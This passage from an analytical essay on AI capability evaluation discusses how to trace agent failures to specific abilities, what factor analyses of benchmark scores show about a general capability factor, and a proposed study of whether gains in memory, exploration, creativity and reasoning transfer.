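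These categories describe what is wrong with the work delivered to a client, but give little indication of which ability the agent lacked. A model that passes 41% of projects may also fail in a different mix of ways.

### Finding out which ability failed

Suppose a client orders a one-minute video about a lamp and supplies a guide that specifies the company's shade of green. The agent delivers a good video, but the last scene uses the wrong green, and the client rejects it. The score records one failed project. At least five different faults could have caused it:

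| What the record of the agent's work shows | Likely weakness | A rerun that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| It never opened the guide | Exploration | Tell it that the guide contains something it needs |
| It read the guide, but a later summary left out the shade | Memory | Put the shade back into its context window |
| It had the shade in view and entered the wrong code | Robust reasoning | Repeat that step several times from the same point |
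| It knew the shade, but its only idea for the lighting changed the colour | Creative insight | Suggest another way to light the scene |
| It entered the right code and the video program ignored it | None of the four | Replace the program |

A coded failure log is a record of this kind for many failed projects, in which reviewers sort the causes into fixed categories. Researchers could build one in these steps:

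1. Save every action, what the agent could see at the time, and everything the harness stored or removed.
2. Work back from the fault in the delivery to the earliest mistake that led to it and that the agent never repaired.
3. Have two people assign a category to that mistake separately, using written rules, and report how often they agree.
4. Restart the agent just before the mistake, with only the suspected problem corrected, and run it several times.
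5. Compare the results with reruns from the same point in which nothing has changed.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because an agent may succeed on another try by luck. If it completes the project in 2 of 10 unchanged reruns and 9 of 10 with the shade restored, losing the shade was probably the main cause of the failure. If it completes 2 of 10 either way, the missing shade was at most one of several problems. In MemoryArena, agents still failed most tasks when given the correct results of earlier subtasks.

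Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by a newer one, and sorted the failures into categories. The newer agent was much better at changing course after a mistake, whereas the older one often repeated actions that hadn't worked. Agents still had trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

When an agent has to look for information, the task fairly clearly calls for exploration. A repeated failed action is harder to interpret, because the agent may have forgotten the first attempt, failed to understand why it went wrong, or had no other idea. To tell these causes apart, evaluators need a log that includes what was in the context window when the agent repeated the action. The agent's explanation is useful evidence, but it may not give the real reason it acted.

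Even with a careful log, reviewers can't always trace a failure to a single cause. Poor memory can make an agent explore badly, which in turn leaves it with less useful information to remember. Reviewers could record every fault that contributed, then rerun some projects with one fault corrected and others with two. If correcting either fault alone rarely helped but correcting both usually did, success depended on both abilities, and reviewers would have missed this if they had counted only the earliest mistake.

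## Does progress on one ability bring progress on the others?

An agent that forgets what it has tried will explore badly, so improving its memory should also improve its exploration. It is less clear whether progress usually spreads from one ability to another. That question combines three claims:

- **Correlation:** models that are better at one ability tend to be better at another.
- **Causation:** improving one ability in a model improves another.
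- **Guarantee:** progress on one ability always brings progress on another.

Two abilities can improve together without either helping the other. Children with bigger feet tend to read better, for example, but only because feet and reading skill both grow with age. Progress on one ability can also help another without guaranteeing that it improves. GPT-5 reasoned far better than GPT-4 but still scored zero for long-term storage, which refutes the guarantee but not the claim that progress on one ability can help another.

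### One factor behind many tests

The main evidence for correlation comes from factor analysis, which here treats AI models as the people taking a set of tests. In its simplest form, it gives each model one general score, G, and predicts every test result from it:

test score = loading × G + remainder

A test's loading measures how closely its scores follow G. When scores are standardized, G explains 81% (0.9²) of the variation between models on a test with a loading of 0.9. The average of the squared loadings is the share of variation across all the tests that G explains. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), the squared loadings of the twelve tests added up to 7.87, so the general factor explained 66% of the variation (7.87/12).

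Other studies have found a similar pattern with different models and tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied openly available models that had not been trained to follow instructions. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) covered newer and harder benchmarks. However, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) needed three factors to explain its results, one each for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word.

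Three studies from 2026 again found one dominant factor: *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh), and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
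| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one, about 97% by three |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Not stated | Up to 39 | About half by one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% by one |

These percentages mostly restate how strongly the tests correlate. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, the largest component explains this share of the variation:

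share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

If twelve tests all correlated at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's study, their first principal component would explain 75% of the variance. Among people, the average correlation between mental tests is only 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac think the average is higher for models partly because their tests were long, which reduces chance variation, and partly because the tests covered a narrower range of abilities.

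The number of factors a study finds depends on its tests and on its rule for when to stop adding factors. Zhu cites a study of 60 models that found eight factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the choice of tests, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a set that covers human intelligence well.

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that none of the tests measures. Ruan and colleagues' eight tests covered knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding several languages. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that they had no creative tasks such as writing poetry. Ilić and Gignac found no standard test of even short-term memory for language models. Zhu's tests included finding information in a long text, but not remembering it from one session to the next. Epoch AI's tests included Factorio,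 a factory-building game that may well require exploration but doesn't score it separately.

The common factor is therefore good evidence that models' abilities in knowledge, mathematics, programming and ordinary reasoning are correlated. It provides almost no evidence about long-term memory or exploration. It also concerns how often models reason correctly, not whether they do so every time.

### Where creativity and memory fit in

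*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, from brainstorming and scientific ideas to stories and jokes. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation between six kinds of task. It correlated at 0.55 with a test of on-the-spot reasoning and at 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Squaring those correlations gives the shared variation, 30% and 38%, so creativity scores overlap with scores on the other two tests but are far from interchangeable with them.

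The 81.5% may be somewhat too high. Language models graded 24 of the sets, and if they all gave higher scores to the same style, a model that wrote in that style would do well on several kinds of task. Beaty and colleagues corrected for how strict each judge was, but that wouldn't remove a bias in scoring that the judges share. They also cite an earlier comparison of 17 models on nine tasks, in which scores agreed more between tasks of the same kind than between tasks of different kinds.

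*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) offers only weak evidence that memory may not improve with general capability. It tests whether a personal agent remembers how its user likes to be helped. Four models' scores did not follow their general capability, but four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the scores average over several memory set-ups.

Haznitrama and colleagues came closest to testing several of the abilities together. They gave ten models a pattern puzzle, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and the card-sorting test with unstated rules. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But results on the picture version of the pattern puzzle barely correlated with the benchmark average (0.09). The box search didn't test storage, because the model received a record of all its earlier moves.

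### When every score rises with time

Newer models usually do better than older ones on almost any test. This alone can make two unrelated abilities look connected, just as foot size and reading ability are correlated in children because both increase with age. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks, but warns that the figure is likely to be higher when the models span many years.

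A partial correlation removes the effect of a third variable. For tests x and y and release date z, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a memory test and a reasoning test correlate at 0.81, and each correlates at 0.9 with release date:

partial correlation = (0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9) / √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0 / 0.19 = 0

Release date then accounts for the whole correlation between the two tests. Among models released at the same time, a model's memory score would not help predict its reasoning score. But if the two tests had correlated at 0.90 instead of 0.81, the result would be 0.09 / 0.19, or 0.47. A small error in the original correlation can therefore change the conclusion.

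In real data, the common factor shrinks after this kind of correction but doesn't disappear. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest component fell from 90% of the variation to 77%, and the remaining correlations averaged 0.71. In Zhu's data, the first of three factors fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation the tests share. That 14.9-point drop is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop.

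Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation between 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters. Kearns argues that the general factor is often a proxy for size. In one analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the common variation, but including size and changing the scale of the scores replaced it with three factors that explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The change of scale seems to be the main reason, because changing the scale alone produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%).

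These corrections can also remove too much. If better training methods gradually improve every ability, controlling for release date will remove the effect of a real common cause. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) similarly argues that creativity requires good ideas as well as new ones, so removing everything it shares with general capability would remove part of creativity itself.

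Correcting for date can also leave other shared causes in place. A well-funded company can improve memory and reasoning in the same year through unrelated projects, and its models will then beat a smaller company's on both.

Krakauer also removed the general component from the scores. The ten correlations that remained averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The general component was close to a plain average of the five tests, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

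The pattern of those correlations is more informative. Scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions remained correlated (0.59), as did scores on school mathematics and programming (0.53). This is still a weak result because it is based on only 19 models.

### Uneven scores and uneven progress

AI systems often do well on one test and worse on a related one. Memory systems do far better on LoCoMo than on MemoryArena, and models did well on TasteVal but poorly on TASTE. The top-scoring models on Humanity's First Exam were less reliable across whole families of questions than on single tries.

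Such gaps are weak evidence of separate abilities, because one test may simply be harder. Suppose a single ability determines success on every test:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If two tests differed only in difficulty, a model with an ability of 2 would score 95% on a test of difficulty −1 and 27% on a test of difficulty 3.

Two models swapping places between tests is stronger evidence that the abilities are separate, because a single ability would put the models in the same order on every test, apart from chance. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness but lost to it on the question families of Humanity's First Exam. Even this evidence is weak, because Astra scored slightly higher on ARC-AGI-3 when each model had its best set-up.

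Changes over time are better evidence if the test stays the same, but improvement in a single ability can still raise two scores by different amounts. In the example above, raising the ability from 2 to 3 adds 3 points on the easy test (95% to 98%) and 23 on the hard one (27% to 50%). The best evidence is one score rising a lot while another has room to rise but doesn't.

A few cases come close to showing progress on one ability without progress on another. Newer models did no better on TASTE during a year of major mathematical proofs, though the test is small enough that it could have missed a modest gain. Agents also became much more accurate over two years, but their consistency improved little, partly because of how consistency was defined.

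Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a similar contrast in July. On MirrorCode, where a model works alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild existing software, the best model scored 56%. On EBR-bench, where models play a complicated board game repeatedly, Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience. But these are two tests at one point in time, and agents did learn over repeated rounds of the invented text games in Learn2Play Bench. A model's ability to learn from experience may depend on the game and the harness.

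### Changing one thing at a time

The best evidence about causes comes from experiments that change one part of how a model works or what it has learned and keep the rest of the model the same.

| What changed | Effect on other results |
|---|---|
| The harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning | GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 |
| The model reasoned before each choice | It lost less reward on slot machines, but GPT-5 mini did worse on two of three search tasks |
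| Training rewarded a small model for finishing tasks | It explored less of an unfamiliar environment |
| Reasoning was switched on for creative tasks | It helped far less than a prompt to "be creative" |
| The harness added notes on the current state | No clear gain in the box search, and a possible gain in card sorting |

In the first row, better memory raised a score on an exploration test, but it may only have removed an obstacle without making the model a better explorer.

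Beaty and colleagues' creativity result suggests that reasoning and creativity are partly separate. It can still fit with the finding that asking for originality hardly increases the variety of a model's answers, because a model can produce an original answer and then repeat it. *CREATE* (2026), which asks models for strong and distinct connections between real concepts, also found that more thinking didn't reliably help.

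Turning on a model's reasoning mode doesn't necessarily make it reason better, though. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, four models did better on a multiple-choice text version of the pattern puzzle with reasoning mode off, apparently because they were more likely to get confused by the wrong options when they reasoned at length. The small effect of reasoning mode on creativity is therefore only weak evidence of how creative a better reasoner would be.

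The box search shows why giving an agent a memory may not be enough. People scored 0.90 out of 1 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so remembering was their main difficulty. Models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version. In one version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with text, which added no new information but was easier for the model to use.

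Adding a memory system can make a model worse. *EvolMem* (2026) added several memory systems to DeepSeek-V3.2, and none beat the model alone overall. With these systems, the model remembered facts about as well as it did without them, but it was clearly worse at carrying over learned procedures. Improving one kind of memory therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement in another.

### Does training transfer?

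Training is the most direct test of transfer, because it changes the model itself. The best-known example of success is training on ordinary web text. Kearns recounts that language models learned only to predict the next word, yet larger ones got better at summarising, judging the tone of a text and drawing inferences. Epoch AI adds that such models soon overtook systems built for a single task. This is strong evidence that one kind of training can improve many abilities. It doesn't show that improvement in one ability improved the others, because the same training could have improved each of them directly.

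Later training has had more mixed effects. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). The models differed in many other ways, but the 2023 data include four versions of GPT-3 and instruction-trained versions of the same sizes. In this comparison, 0 is the average of all 29 models:

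| Parameters | Predicting text: GPT-3 | Predicting text: instruction-trained | Reasoning: GPT-3 | Reasoning: instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | −0.51 | −4.00 | −0.57 | −0.54 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.14 | −1.65 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| 13 billion | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| 175 billion | 0.13 | 0.45 | −0.02 | 3.11 |

The three smaller models got worse at predicting text and no better at reasoning. The largest got much better at reasoning and no worse at predicting text. The models in each pair may differ in more than instruction training, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the same training can cause a trade-off in a small model and not in a large one. The finding that training narrowed exploration also comes from a small model, with 4 billion parameters, and may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

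Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simple benchmarks, using a formula fitted only to weaker models. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. This shows that agent skills and programming rose together in a regular way, but not that teaching a model to program would make it a better agent.

### A general ability with gaps, or separate abilities?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

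The first reading is compatible with gaps in ability. A person with amnesia may still reason well, and a model with frozen weights may likewise lack only a way to store what it learns. This reading predicts that filling a gap will sometimes produce a large and sudden improvement, as happened when the ARC-AGI-3 harness let GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning. It also fits the broad gains from training on web text and the large common factor that remains after correcting for release date.

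If the second reading is right, an ability will improve mainly where developers work on it. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component in its data and named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored highest on it. Those models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was known to focus on at the time. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI considers it slight evidence.

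Epoch AI gives more weight to how much developers spend on training environments for particular industries. Developers would have less need for these environments if progress on one ability improved all the others. But training in them might also improve other abilities, so the spending is not conclusive evidence.

A common factor can arise even without a general ability. Krakauer cites the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's old explanation of human intelligence, in which each test draws on many small skills. Suppose there are 100 equally important and unrelated skills, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Improving one small skill would help on most tests but not all.

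Progress on one of the four abilities probably helps some of the others, but not all of them. Exploration requires reasoning about what to try and remembering what happened, so it should gain from progress on both reasoning and memory. Long-term memory and creative insight have much less to do with each other, so there is little reason to expect progress on one to help the other. This is a judgement based on what the tasks require, since no study has measured all four abilities in the same models.

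### A study that could decide

Such a study would need tests that differ in the ability they measure and in as little else as possible. All four could use the same invented office software:

- **Memory:** use a decision from an earlier session.
- **Exploration:** find out what an undocumented button does.
- **Creative insight:** reach a goal after the usual method stops working.
- **Robust reasoning:** do one calculation correctly in ten different wordings.

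The researchers would adjust the tests until an average model scored about 50% on each, which leaves room for scores to rise or fall. They would also need several versions of each test, because a single version might measure skill at that particular task rather than the broader ability. Repeated testing would show how much scores vary by chance.

Next, they would test many models released within a few months of one another, counting different settings of the same model only once. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be zero or very strong. With 100 models, the interval narrows to 0.34–0.63.

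Zhu proposes two checks on whether a new test measures something distinct. The first is whether the test separates from the general factor after correcting for release date. The second is whether several factors taken from the other tests predict its scores better than a single overall average does. In Zhu's data, tests of paid professional work and tool use failed the first check but mostly passed the second, where using several factors raised the explained variation from 77% to 81%. Some prediction methods reversed that result. The second check would have little to detect in a new exploration test unless the data also included other exploration tests.

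The researchers would then change one component at a time. *Harness the Memory* (2026) does this for memory, changing only the memory store while keeping three models and four benchmarks the same. *VehicleMemBench* (2026) also tests the agent with the correct memories supplied directly. If an agent completes 45% of tasks with its own memory and 60% with the correct memories, it achieves 75% of the performance it could have had. Better memory wouldn't fix the 40% of tasks it fails even with the correct memories. For exploration, researchers could give the agent a scripted explorer's observations, as *Theory of Space* does, and for insight, a hint about the approach.

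Finally, they would make five copies of one model, train each of four on a different ability, and train the fifth on unrelated material for the same amount of time. Testing all five on everything would show how much transfers:

transfer = gain on an untrained ability / gain on the trained ability

The researchers would measure both gains against the fifth copy. If memory training adds 10 points to the memory score and 4 to the exploration score, the transfer is 40%. A general ability would produce substantial transfer in every direction, while separate abilities would produce almost none. If memory training helped exploration but exploration training didn't help memory, neither explanation would be right. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with small and large models, because results from the instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 suggest that the answer can change with model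 size.
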